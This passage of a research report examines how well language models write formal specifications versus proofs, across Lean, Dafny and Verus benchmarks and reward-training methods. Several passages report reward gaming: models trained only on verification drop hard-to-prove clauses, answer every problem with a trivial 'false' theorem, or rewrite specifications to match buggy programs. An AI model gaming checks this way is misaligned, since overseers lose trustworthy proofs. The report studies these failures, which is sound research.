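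For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and *k* = 2, counting from zero, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The tests also include three wrong outputs, [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4]. Each breaks exactly one clause of the postcondition, so a specification that leaves out any clause will accept one of the wrong outputs. The median task has five correct examples and 12 wrong ones.

OpenAI's o3 did best among the general models. In one attempt per task, it wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a successful proof for 4.9%. The prover model Goedel-Prover-V2 completed 11.2% of the proofs, and up to 64 rounds of revision with Lean's error messages raised the best proof score to 20.1%. A funder in 2025 would have concluded from these figures that proving was the bottleneck, and Ye and colleagues called for better provers.

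The specification task was easier than it would be in practice because Ye and colleagues had rewritten descriptions that were too short or ambiguous to specify. The models had to express the requirements in Lean without having to decide what those requirements should be.

Proving then improved quickly. By December 2025, Aristotle had proved about 85% of the goals, although the formulas in many VERINA specifications make the proofs easier.

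### A newer model, but no usable score

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for the VERINA tasks and for 161 tasks from another Lean benchmark, CLEVER. They tried four set-ups with different prompts, output formats and retries. In the best one, 95 of the 189 VERINA specifications (50.3%) passed every test, slightly fewer than o3's score from the year before.

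The comparison means very little, because none of the other 94 is a confirmed mistake. The testing software crashed or reported an error on 11, could not handle 24, and reached no clear result on 59, so the true pass rate on these tests could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Across all four set-ups, software errors account for 357 of the 469 recorded failures. One set-up scored zero even though 173 of its specifications compiled.

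One task requires a program to remove duplicates from a list of integers and sort the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification required an output with no repeats, in ascending order, containing the same integers as the input. That describes the right answer, but Lean could not turn the conditions into a check it could run, and the software recorded a failure on all 20 tests.

Nair and colleagues also show how a bad specification can get a perfect score. For the task of returning any integer larger than *x*, they wrote a specification with a precondition that no input satisfies. It accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, because the tests checked only the postcondition. A proof based on this specification would cover no inputs. Only a separate test of which inputs the precondition accepts exposed the fault.

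Their study had no proof task, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better at specifying or proving.

### Both skills on CLEVER

CLEVER does allow that comparison. Its 161 problems come from HumanEval, and each has a reference specification written by a person. A model first writes its own specification from the description, without seeing the reference, and then proves the two equivalent. Next, it writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps for more than one problem.

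In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the evaluation with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. The agents could compile their work and search Lean's library. They also looked for mistakes in the benchmark and found arguably wrong reference specifications for 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 problems.

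The table covers only problems with correct references. It shows each agent's first attempt, with no guidance beyond the task instructions. A specification counts as valid if the agent compared it with the reference and judged it a reasonable reading of the description.

| Model | Specification judged valid, of 80 | Specification proved equivalent, of 80 | Program written and proved, of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
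| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 (88%) | 58 (73%) | 70 (90%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 (81%) | 48 (60%) | 72 (92%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52 (65%) | 33 (41%) | 53 (68%) |

If a specification has to be proved equivalent to the reference, models score 17 to 32 percentage points lower on specifications than on proofs, a reversal of the order since 2025. If a specification only has to be a reasonable interpretation of the task, Claude and Kimi each do about as well on specifications as on proofs, and GPT-5.4 does 11 points worse on specifications. Sosso and colleagues then gave the agents example inputs and outputs and advice drawn from Claude's first run. This raised the share of valid specifications to 95% for Claude, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 71% for Kimi, so two of the three models scored slightly higher on specifications than on proofs.

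Neither way of counting is fully reliable. Requiring equivalence penalises a model for settling an ambiguity differently from the person who wrote the reference, and being better at Lean does not help a model know which reading the user intended. The most common disagreement was about which inputs count as valid. Sosso and colleagues took 105 problems on which Claude had still not matched the reference with the added advice, and asked it to write out every reasonable reading. It produced 290 specifications, and only 15, on 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference.

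The count of valid specifications is probably too high, because the model that wrote each specification also judged it. On a different benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that tests had already shown to be wrong, and it approved 49 of them. The agents on CLEVER had an advantage because they could compare their work with a reference and try to prove the two equivalent. Sosso and colleagues also inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable. CLEVER's developers confirmed the faults in the benchmark but did not confirm that the new specifications were valid.

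These results are also hard to compare with o3's. On VERINA, o3 had one attempt to prove properties of a program it was given. The agents on CLEVER had many turns and Lean tools, and they wrote their own programs, so they could choose ones that were easy to reason about. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier test in which frontier reasoning models completed at most 23.6% of CLEVER's correctness proofs, so tools may account for much of the progress in proving. The 47-point lead that specifications had over proofs in 2025 has disappeared, but it is unclear how much of that change is due to better models.

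### What people and models get wrong

Most of the mistakes in CLEVER's references came from writing conditions in Lean. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain errors of this kind, such as "and" where the condition needed "if … then", or missing brackets. In 21, the writer had misread the description.

One reference specification, for the area of a triangle, is missing brackets. Its writer seems to have meant that the area is zero if the base is zero, and that otherwise twice the area divided by the base equals the height. Without the brackets, Lean applies both conditions only when the base is zero, so the reference accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3, as Nair and colleagues point out. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required the area to be half the base times the height, so it could not be proved equivalent to the reference.

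Even the reference for adding two numbers is faulty as Nair and colleagues print it. It requires only that some number *r* exist such that, if the function returns *r* for *x* and *y*, then *r* − *x* − *y* = 0. Any number that the function does not return meets this condition, so the reference accepts a function that always returns 7. It should instead require that the function returns *r* and that *r* − *x* − *y* = 0. Nair and colleagues read the reference as equivalent to the model's specification, which required the function to return *x* + *y*.

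By contrast, almost all the faults in Claude's specifications were errors of meaning, mostly missing constraints, rather than errors in Lean. There were only ten faults in the first run and two after Claude received advice. In mathematics, too, newer models seldom struggle to write valid Lean. Errors of meaning are more dangerous than errors in Lean, though, because a missing constraint can let a verifier approve a wrong program.

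The faulty references also show how many bad specifications a prover exposes. While trying to prove programs correct, the three agents reported between 39 and 44 faulty references, about half the total. In another 24 to 34 cases, they wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty reference. This happened more often when the fault made the reference weaker. A stronger prover does not help with a reference like the one for addition, because every program satisfies it.

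The agents did even better when they wrote their own specifications. Over two runs, Claude wrote a specification that it judged valid, then a matching program and proof, for 151 of the 157 solvable problems. GPT-5.4 did so for about 90% and Kimi for about 75%. Short functions of this kind, taken from a well-known benchmark, no longer distinguish the best models.

### Harder problems with hidden tests

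Agarwal and colleagues set a harder test with Verus-SpecBench, which contains 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent reads a problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The evaluator checks them against hidden test cases, first by attempting a proof in Verus and, if that fails, by compiling the specification into a program and running it. A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every case.

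Good tests for whether a specification is too loose are hard to find, and Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces contests. In a Codeforces "hack", a competitor tries to break someone else's accepted solution by submitting an awkward input. If Codeforces marks the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it. If the input is valid and the solution gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. On average, each problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid ones, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones.

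Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The second column below gives the share of specifications that passed every test. The third gives the share that passed when the tests that a specification should reject are left out.

| Model | Passed every test | Accepted everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
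| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Most of the 20-point gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini comes from specifications that accept things they should reject. Without the tests that check for this, the gap shrinks to about 6 points. Both models usually wrote specifications that accepted valid inputs and correct outputs. But about a quarter of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications that did so also accepted something they should have rejected, compared with about 6% of Gemini's. In one contest problem, some models' specifications accepted pairs of numbers that shared a factor, which the task ruled out. In another, they accepted rectangles that were not the best possible.

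The test conditions may have encouraged this. Agents could check their drafts against three sample cases, all of which a correct specification accepts. They got warnings when a draft was too strict but none when it was too loose.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid specifications for 88% of the CLEVER problems with correct references, but passed only 51% of these contest problems, which are harder and use hidden tests that are stricter than the model's own judgement. Claude passed an average of 66% to 71% of the tests in each category, which suggests that many of its specifications failed completely, perhaps because they didn't compile or the budget ran out. Compilation and syntax errors were also a major problem for the open models. The scores therefore reflect knowledge of Verus as well as the ability to capture a problem's meaning.

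Coding was easier for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing specifications. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that it had specified wrongly and for which each input has only one correct output. It solved 153 of them in Python, so it evidently understood those problems well enough to compute the answer. However, Python is much more common than Verus in training data, so some of the wrong specifications may be due to weaker command of Verus. The study had no proof task, so it doesn't show whether specification also lags behind proof.

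These models date from around early 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since done far better than GPT-5.2 at writing formal statements of textbook theorems, so the Verus-SpecBench scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Specifications taken from existing code

In many studies of "specification generation", the model is given a program and must write a specification that the program meets. This differs from writing down what a user wants. The model can derive the specification from the code, and success usually means that a verifier accepts the result.

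In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on programs with multiple functions. Their benchmark, DafnyComp, has 300 verified Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which the output of one is the input of the next. They removed the preconditions and postconditions, along with clauses about memory and termination, and asked models to restore them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 7% of programs verified within eight attempts. Most models stayed below 2%, although models had scored above 58% on earlier single-function benchmarks.

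The specifications of chained functions have to fit together. Suppose one function requires a nonempty list, and the function before it always produces one but has a postcondition that doesn't guarantee it. Dafny will reject the program even though it works. Fragile specifications of this general kind made up 39% of the failures that Xu and colleagues analysed, the largest group.

Models from 2024 and 2025 scored low on DafnyComp, which shows that they had trouble making contracts consistent across functions. Even a high score would not show that the contracts were faithful. No later function depends on the last postcondition in the chain, so that postcondition could be nearly trivial and still pass.

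The word "specification" sometimes also includes parts of the proof. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied 303 C functions in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*. VeriFast is a verifier based on separation logic, which tracks which parts of memory a function may use. To verify a short function that adds an item to the end of a list, a programmer writes one line of precondition, one line of postcondition, and another 34 lines of annotations for the proof, compared with 16 lines of program code.

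Models produced annotations that verified for only 31.4% of the functions, but about 92% of their preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour. Some prompts already contained those conditions in formal language, so the 92% partly measures copying. Still, the models struggled mainly with the proof. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier rather than from general mistakes in logic. In VERINA's terms, proofs lagged behind specifications for these models, which date from around 2025.

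*OSVBench*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, contains 245 tasks about the system calls of Hyperkernel, a small operating-system kernel. A system call is a request that a program makes to the operating system, for example for memory. The model receives both a description of the call and its code, which may contain a deliberate bug, along with five worked examples. This input is often longer than 20,000 tokens. The model has to specify how the call changes the kernel's state. Its specification counts as correct if the verifier reaches the same verdict with it as with an expert's specification on every kernel in a set that includes faulty ones.

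The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, got 55.1% right. It scored 63.3% when the code in the prompt was correct and between 40.7% and 52.8% when it contained a bug, depending on the type of bug. GPT-4o also did worse with every type of bug, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with all but one, which slightly improved its score. The models seem to have written the bugs into their specifications, even though the description gave the right behaviour.

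OSVBench also provides evidence on whether reasoning training improves specification writing. GPT-4o scored 38.8%, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored 23.7% and 22.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 40.8%, compared with 46.5% for DeepSeek-Chat, the same developer's general model. If training on mathematics with checked answers strongly improved specification writing, the reasoning models should have scored higher. But they differ from the others in more than their mathematics training, and they may cope less well with very long prompts full of examples. The result is evidence against a large automatic benefit in early reasoning models, but all the models tested are old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

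### When the program may be wrong

A faithful specification should make verification fail if the program has a bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether specifications written by language models do this. For 500 contest problems, they collected 500 correct C programs and 903 incorrect ones, all based on solutions that people had submitted. Three models, with extended reasoning switched off, wrote annotations that the verifier Frama-C then checked against the program.

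For correct programs, the models did best when they saw only the code. Across the three models, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the programs in that condition, 18.5% when the model also saw the description, and 9.3% when it saw only the description and the function's name and types.

One problem shows how the description can reduce the score. It defines a sequence of diamonds that starts with a single cell. Each later diamond adds all the cells that share a side with the one before, so the sizes begin 1, 5, 13. The program computes the size as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C verified the program at once. When it also saw the description, it defined the size step by step, as the problem does. Frama-C then had to prove by induction that this definition gives the same sizes as the formula, and it failed.

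The specification that failed is the more useful one. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2*n*(*n* + 1) + 1, a postcondition copied from the code would contain the same mistake, and the program would still pass verification. The step-by-step version would not match the program, starting with the first diamond, where the faulty formula gives 5 instead of 1.

For incorrect programs, each model received the description and the code without being told that the code was wrong. Wang and colleagues ran each specification on test cases to check whether it matched the description. By this measure, GPT-5.5 wrote a faithful specification for 26.0% of the incorrect programs, GPT-5.4 mini for 24.6% and DeepSeek-V4 Pro for 24.3%.

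GPT-5.5, the strongest model, has a surprisingly small lead, given that 81% of its specifications were well formed, compared with 54% and 57% for the other two models. The lead is small partly because the automatic method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, many of which were complex. If all 303 were faithful, its score would be 60%. When people reviewed 50 of its specifications, they found 15 faithful ones, while the automatic method had found seven. Among the specifications that the method could classify, the faithful share was almost identical for all three models, at 54% to 55%. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 is better at the annotation language but not clearly better at capturing the description's meaning.

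The most serious failures are incorrect programs that pass verification. GPT-5.5's specifications let through 33 of the 903, compared with 69 for DeepSeek and 83 for GPT-5.4 mini. If half of all programs are incorrect, then the share of verified programs that are correct is *c* / (*c* + *w*), where *c* is the share of correct programs that pass and *w* is the share of incorrect programs that pass.

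| Model | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Verified programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

By this measure, the stronger model is much better. But about one in eight of its certificates would still be for an incorrect program, which is far less assurance than people expect from a proof.

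A specification can let a bug through because it is too weak or because it describes what the faulty program does. Wang and colleagues found the second problem was more common for every model, with 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases. A test for trivial specifications would miss specifications of the second kind, because they can describe the wrong behaviour in precise detail.

Feedback from the verifier does not reliably solve this. Wang and colleagues had models first work out the expected behaviour from the description, then write the annotations and revise them up to three times. Across the three models, the share of correct programs that verified rose from 18.5% to 24.3%, and the share of incorrect programs with faithful specifications rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, however, the share of incorrect programs with faithful specifications peaked after one revision and then fell. When verification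 fails, the model has to identify whether the program or the specification is wrong, and changing the specification to match the program is often the easiest way to remove the error.

### What the safety argument needs

The case for using proofs to keep AI systems safe depends on specifications written from what people intend the system to do. Proving that a system meets a specification inferred from the system itself can show only that it does what it already does, including anything harmful. Such a specification can still help engineers understand an old, undocumented system or check that a rewritten program behaves like the original.

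The proof hints, however, have to come from the code. A model can't say what stays true on every pass through a loop it hasn't seen, which helps explain why models verified so few programs from descriptions alone. It would therefore be sensible to write the precondition and postcondition before the model sees the program, then let the model change only the hints. Sosso and colleagues separated the work in this way when they added a step to CLEVER's procedure in which each agent wrote a program to meet a specification it had written earlier. In the experiment with faulty programs, the model could keep changing everything.

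Results on specifications inferred from code are therefore weak evidence about the differential-acceleration worry. DafnyComp's 7% does not show how well models capture intent, and neither would a future score of 90%. Most benchmarks of verified programming supply the specification, so progress on them shows only that models are getting better at writing code and proofs. Sosso and colleagues list several of these benchmarks, including the vericoding benchmark, which covers Dafny, Verus and Lean.

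CLEVER and Verus-SpecBench are the better evidence, but they cover single functions with finished descriptions. For a whole system, someone must also choose the general properties that matter. Hyperkernel specifies these in a separate layer, with rules such as "a page of memory that has an owner is not free." Li and colleagues did not let the models write this layer. They reasoned that if a model wrote both layers, verification might succeed only because the model's general rules were too weak to catch the errors.

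## What training directly on specifications adds

Developers can also train a model directly by rewarding it for the specifications it writes. If a little of this training greatly improves the specifications of a model already trained heavily on mathematics, the mathematics training had left that skill undeveloped. But the mathematics training may still have taught the model most of what it needed, with direct training supplying only the last part. That would be a delayed benefit like the one Pang and colleagues found in other subjects.

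### When only verification counts

Under the simplest reward scheme, the model writes a specification for a given program and earns a reward if a program verifier proves that the program meets it. *Re:Form* used this reward to train models to add preconditions, postconditions and proof hints to Dafny programs. As training went on, more of the programs passed verification, but fewer of the specifications were as strong as the reference specifications. The models had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

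The remedy was an extra reward for logical strength. Let *P* and *Q* be the reference precondition and postcondition, and *P*′ and *Q*′ the model's. To earn the extra reward, the model's specification must allow Dafny to prove both

*P* ⇒ *P*′ and *P* ⇒ (*Q*′ ⇒ *Q*).

The condition on *P*′ means the model's precondition accepts every input the reference accepts. The condition on *Q*′ means that, on those inputs, the model's postcondition rules out everything the reference rules out. In the binary search, this test would catch the two faults that a prover misses, namely the precondition that requires a strictly increasing array and the postcondition that accepts any position of k.

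With this reward, slightly fewer programs passed verification, but the specifications stopped getting weaker. On DafnyComp, the benchmark of chained functions, the 14-billion-parameter model produced verified programs 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a copy that had only imitated examples. Its specifications were at least as strong as the reference 7.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the copy. Both rates are still low, and the method needs a reference for every training program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training references, so a weak specification could earn full credit if its reference was also weak.

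A model that writes only the program can also meet a faulty specification without solving the intended task. This happened in Tan's experiments because some specifications required too little and others already contained the answer. Tan later had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and only 1,149 passed the filter.

### Tests that a weak specification fails

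*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference specification with tests. A language model generates inputs for a program, the program runs on them, and the model generates plausible wrong outputs. In one example, the program returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct output is 5, and the wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty array, the wrong output is 99.

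The reward has four stages, and a specification that fails one of the first three earns nothing from later stages.

| Stage | Requirement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The answer contains a Dafny file | 0.05 |
| Compilation | The file compiles | 0.15 |
| Verification | Dafny proves that the program meets the specification | 0.30 |
| Tests | The specification rejects the wrong outputs | 0.50 × the share rejected |

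Suppose the model writes a specification that requires a nonempty array and a result at least as large as every element. Dafny can verify this, but the specification accepts the wrong outputs 14 and 100 and allows any output for the empty array. It rejects one of the four wrong outputs and earns 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625. If the model drops the precondition and adds that the result for a nonempty array must be one of its elements, the specification rejects three of the four and earns 0.875. To earn the full reward of 1, it must also require −1 for the empty array. Without the tests, all three versions would earn 0.50, so the reward would not favor the strongest.

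A model gets no reward if it changes the program, adds an unproved assumption, or writes a trivial specification, such as a postcondition that is always true. Without the last rule, a trivial specification that verifies would get more reward than a serious attempt that fails to verify.

Huang and colleagues use "completeness" to mean the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. In this report's terms, that is closer to soundness, because it measures whether a specification accepts things it should rule out. It also penalises an overly narrow precondition, since a specification allows any output for inputs that its precondition excludes. But it compares the specification with what the program does, not with what it was meant to do. If a program meant to return the largest element returned the second-largest by mistake, the tests would treat the largest as a wrong output.

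To find out what each stage contributes, they trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives results on DafnyComp programs, with one attempt per program.

| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the tests | Less than 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without verification | Less than 1.72% | 29.42% |
| Imitation only | 1.72% | 17.80% |

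Removing the tests lowered the paper's completeness score by 14.1%, or about three percentage points. The full reward had raised the score by 4.4 points over imitation, so the tests account for about 70% of that gain.

The version trained without verification has the highest completeness score but the fewest verified programs. Its score is several times the share of programs verified, so it evidently includes specifications that failed verification. Such a specification can score well on completeness by rejecting nearly everything, including the right answers. A higher completeness score therefore indicates better specifications only if the share of verified programs does not fall.

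Training the 7-billion-parameter model on tests raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 18.15% after imitation to 24.30%, and nearly doubled the share of programs verified, to 10.40%. A copy trained with a reward like Re:Form's rejected only 17.58% of wrong outputs. It also did worse on the measure its reward was based on. Only 3.02% of its specifications were at least as strong as the reference, compared with 5.87% for the model trained on tests.

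For example, one program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference specification requires only that the item exist if the result is true, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. The model trained with references added that the result must be true if the first item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference and already earned full reward, so improving it could not raise the reward. The model trained on tests required the result to be true exactly when at least one item matches. The reference rejected two of the eight wrong outputs, the specification with the added clause rejected five, and the exact one rejected all eight.

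### Rewards for mathematical statements

*StepFun-Formalizer* is more informative about mathematics training because it starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model known for strong reasoning in informal mathematics and coding. That model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 rather than through its own reinforcement learning, so the paper tests RLVR only indirectly.

The StepFun team trained it in three stages. It first imitated about 183,000 translations by Kimina's formalizer. It then imitated 5,800 examples in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained how to get from an informal problem to a trusted Lean statement. Finally, it went through 450 steps of reinforcement learning on the same 5,800 problems, with a reward of 1 if an automatic search proved its statement equivalent to the trusted one and 0 otherwise.

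The table shows BEq@1, the percentage of first attempts that the search proved equivalent to the reference. The last column gives the best score among the comparison's general models, which date from 2025.

| Benchmark | Problems | Starting model | Fully trained model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH-Lite | 425 | 5.2 | 38.3 | 22.6 |
| ProverBench | 174 | 5.4 | 25.1 | 24.7 |
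| CombiBench | 100 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 9.7 |

Imitation raised the average from about 0.046 to 0.258, a gain of about 21 percentage points, and reinforcement learning added another 4.5, bringing it to 0.303. The starting figure is an estimate that weights the three benchmarks by their number of problems, a method that reproduces the final average. Most of the trained model's advantage over general models is on FormalMATH-Lite, which resembles the training data. General models without this training did better on CombiBench, whose combinatorial problems often describe real-world situations.

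The model needed surprisingly little direct training. When the team left out the 183,000 translations, training on 5,800 problems still raised its ProverBench score from 5.4% to 24.5%, although Claude had supplied the explanations. The full procedure reached 25.1%.

The choice of explanations mattered too. In another version, the model imitated Claude 4's reasoning while translating problems, and its ProverBench score fell to 21.8%. Claude 4 had often tried to solve the problem instead of stating it. In one problem, donuts are sold by the dozen at $7.49, and the lowest cost of at least 550 donuts is given as $344.54. A faithful translation would state that $344.54 is the lowest cost of any purchase that provides enough donuts. Claude 4 instead wrote the calculation, dividing 550 by 12, rounding up and multiplying by the price. It also used a Lean function that doesn't exist. Mathematics training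 rewards solving problems, and the habit of solving them can evidently interfere when the task is to state what counts as a solution.

The team also had Kimina-Prover attempt Lean versions of 10,000 problems, 16 times each. It proved 4,940 of the statements written by StepFun-Formalizer and 4,549 of those written by Kimina's formalizer. This makes StepFun-Formalizer more useful to a developer of provers but, as with Mathesis, it isn't evidence that its statements are more faithful.

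Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained a model to translate problems into Lean without using trusted Lean statements. They used 859 informal problems from miniF2F and ProofNet, and rewarded a translation only if it compiled and DeepSeek-V3 judged that it matched the problem. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged the translations in the tests after training. According to the paper's abstract, the training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's acceptance rate on ProofNet from 4.04% to 26.15%, though the training had included those same problems without their Lean versions. On 1,000 new problems from undergraduate textbooks, the rate rose from 2.4% to 9.6%.

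The reward needed both the judge and the compiler. Without the judge, the model learned to answer every problem with the same theorem stating "false", which always compiled but never matched the problem. Without the compiler, it copied the informal text into its answer, which passed the test judge 75% of the time but almost never compiled.

Even with both checks, most of the improvement on the textbook problems came from writing valid Lean. The compile rate rose from 3.7% to 18.6%. The share of compiling statements that the test judge accepted fell from 65% to 52%, though the few that compiled at first were probably for easier problems. Imitating 25,200 translations gave a similar compile rate, 20.4%, but the test judge accepted only 37% of the statements that compiled. Rewarding faithfulness therefore seems to preserve meaning better than imitation does.

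However, the test judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted more statements than human reviewers did. Of the trained model's statements that compiled, the judge accepted 50.4% and the reviewers accepted 38.8%. The gap was about as large for an existing formalizer without this training, where the judge accepted 37.4% and the reviewers 25.0%. Huang, Jin and colleagues therefore found no sign that the model had learned to exploit its reward.

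### How much had mathematics training left out?

The studies of mathematical statements suggest that mathematics training left two small models with little usable skill at writing formal statements. StepFun's starting model could reason about mathematics but rarely wrote a statement that matched the reference. *FormaRL* tested DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model tuned for mathematics, on the textbook problems. Only 0.1% of its first attempts were acceptable, compared with 2.4% for the coding model. Reinforcement learning would have had almost no good translations to reward, so the team first trained the model on 1,000 translation pairs.

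After that, the mathematics model learned about as well as the coding model. It scored 8.6% on the textbook problems, compared with 9.6% for the coding model, and 31.81% on ProofNet, compared with 26.15%. The comparison is rough because the models come from different developers and only the mathematics model was trained on the extra pairs. But the results fit the idea that mathematical knowledge helps a model write specifications once it has learned the formal language and the task. If so, a model trained on mathematics doesn't gain this skill by default, but can learn it with little extra training.

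The studies of Dafny provide less evidence about the effect of training on mathematics. Their models had learned Dafny by imitation before reinforcement learning, and Re:Form's models wrote their answers without first reasoning. A habit of careful reasoning learned from mathematics would have had little chance to help.

All of these models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and small models have more to gain from learning a rare language. GPT-6 Astra already writes valid Lean for 94% of textbook statements, so training like FormaRL's could add far less to it. Direct training can still help larger models, though. In *SpecRL*, the relative gain in wrong outputs rejected grew from 13.5% for the smallest model to 33.9% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The much larger gain on VERINA in *AuXSpec* came from a 27-billion-parameter model whose training included only 208 steps of reinforcement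 learning.

*SpecRL* also makes a limited comparison between its 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.1, a frontier model from late 2025. With one attempt per program, the smaller model rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs and GPT-5.1 rejected 19.6%, although GPT-5.1 verified slightly more programs. With eight attempts, the two models rejected almost the same share of wrong outputs, and GPT-5.1 verified 22.8% of programs compared with the smaller model's 16.8%. A much larger general model had not made this kind of training redundant, but it could match most of the result with more attempts. Specifications from both models still needed checking before anyone could rely on them.

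### Will developers train this skill anyway?

Now that rewards for specifications exist, developers might use them for ordinary commercial reasons. Doing so takes little money or computing power. The tests for *SpecRL* cost about $250, and training all four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards. By comparison, *Re:Form* cites an earlier project in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs. Companies are already involved. StepFun is a commercial developer, and one of *SpecRL*'s authors works at Tencent.

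Better specifications can also make proofs easier. A weak specification of one function can block the proof of another that depends on it, as in DafnyComp. *SpecRL* attributes much of its improvement in verification to this effect. A developer who cares only about verified programs therefore has a reason to train models to write precise specifications for a program's internal functions. This incentive doesn't extend to the top-level specification, because no other function depends on it.

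*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can also pursue verified programming without training models to write specifications. The team, from Berkeley and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, trained models with up to 35 billion parameters to write code and proofs for given specifications. On unseen DafnyBench tasks, the share of programs verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The models also got better at ordinary software repair, resolving 72.5% of issues from real projects, up from 59.6%, as measured by each project's own tests.

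The reward penalizes any change to the specification, so a program that passes verification only because the model altered the specification scores lower than a partial proof of the original. This prevents cheating, but it also means the model gets no practice at writing specifications. Results like these give companies a reason to acquire more specifications for training, but companies could buy those or have another model write them. This fits the differential-acceleration worry that money will go to code and proofs while the specification stays fixed.

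A more basic objection to the commercial argument is that every reward needs some other record of what the specification should mean.

| Training method | Source of the intended meaning | How the reward can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *SpecRL* | An existing program | The program has a bug |
| *Re:Form* | A specification written by Claude | The reference is too weak |
| *StepFun-Formalizer* | A trusted Lean statement | The search misses an equivalent statement |
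| *FormaRL* | The informal text, as read by a language model | The judge misreads the text or the statement |

*FormaRL* comes closest to avoiding this problem, since it needs only informal text. But its judge has to be very reliable, because training samples many statements and reinforces the ones the judge approves. In a test on ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 93.5% of deliberately altered statements. If its mistakes were independent, it would approve at least one of eight wrong statements about 42% of the time, since 1 − 0.935⁸ ≈ 0.42. If all eight attempts at a problem were wrong and the judge approved one, GRPO would give that one the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

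Still, a model may not need tests or references after training. A model trained on mathematics problems with known answers can then solve problems whose answers nobody has supplied, and specification could work the same way. The evidence for this is mixed. Training on 859 problems improved results on unfamiliar textbooks, and the Dafny models improved on longer programs than those they had trained on. But StepFun-Formalizer lost its lead over general models on the benchmark least like its training data.

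Companies have good reasons to train models to specify functions and state theorems, where programs, tests and trusted examples are plentiful. The same rewards are much less likely to teach a model to specify what counts as harm to people. There is no correct program to run, experts may disagree about the reference specification, and a judge would have to decide what counts as harm, which is the question the specification is supposed to answer.

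## What results would refute the worry

The differential-acceleration worry combines three claims, and evidence could refute any one of them without refuting the others. The lag claim is that AI reaches a given level of skill at writing specifications later than it reaches that level at proving. The weak-coupling claim is that training on mathematics does little to improve the specifications AI writes. The remainder claim is that ordinary training of every kind, including training on code and human feedback, will not close the gap before the gap matters.

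Specification could lag by years even if mathematics training helped it a great deal, because it started lower. Mathematics training could also contribute nothing while training on code closed the gap. The case for separate funding depends mostly on the remainder claim, since funding achieves little if the skill would arrive just as soon without it. Evidence about the lag, and about how much mathematics training improves specification, helps predict whether that claim is true.

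### Measuring lag and coupling

Suppose each problem in a set has an informal text and a formal statement that experts have checked. Let *P*(*t*) be the share of the formal statements that the best model available at time *t* can prove, and let *S*(*t*) be the share of the informal texts for which the best model can write a faithful specification. For programming problems, proving means writing a program and showing by proof that it meets the experts' specification.

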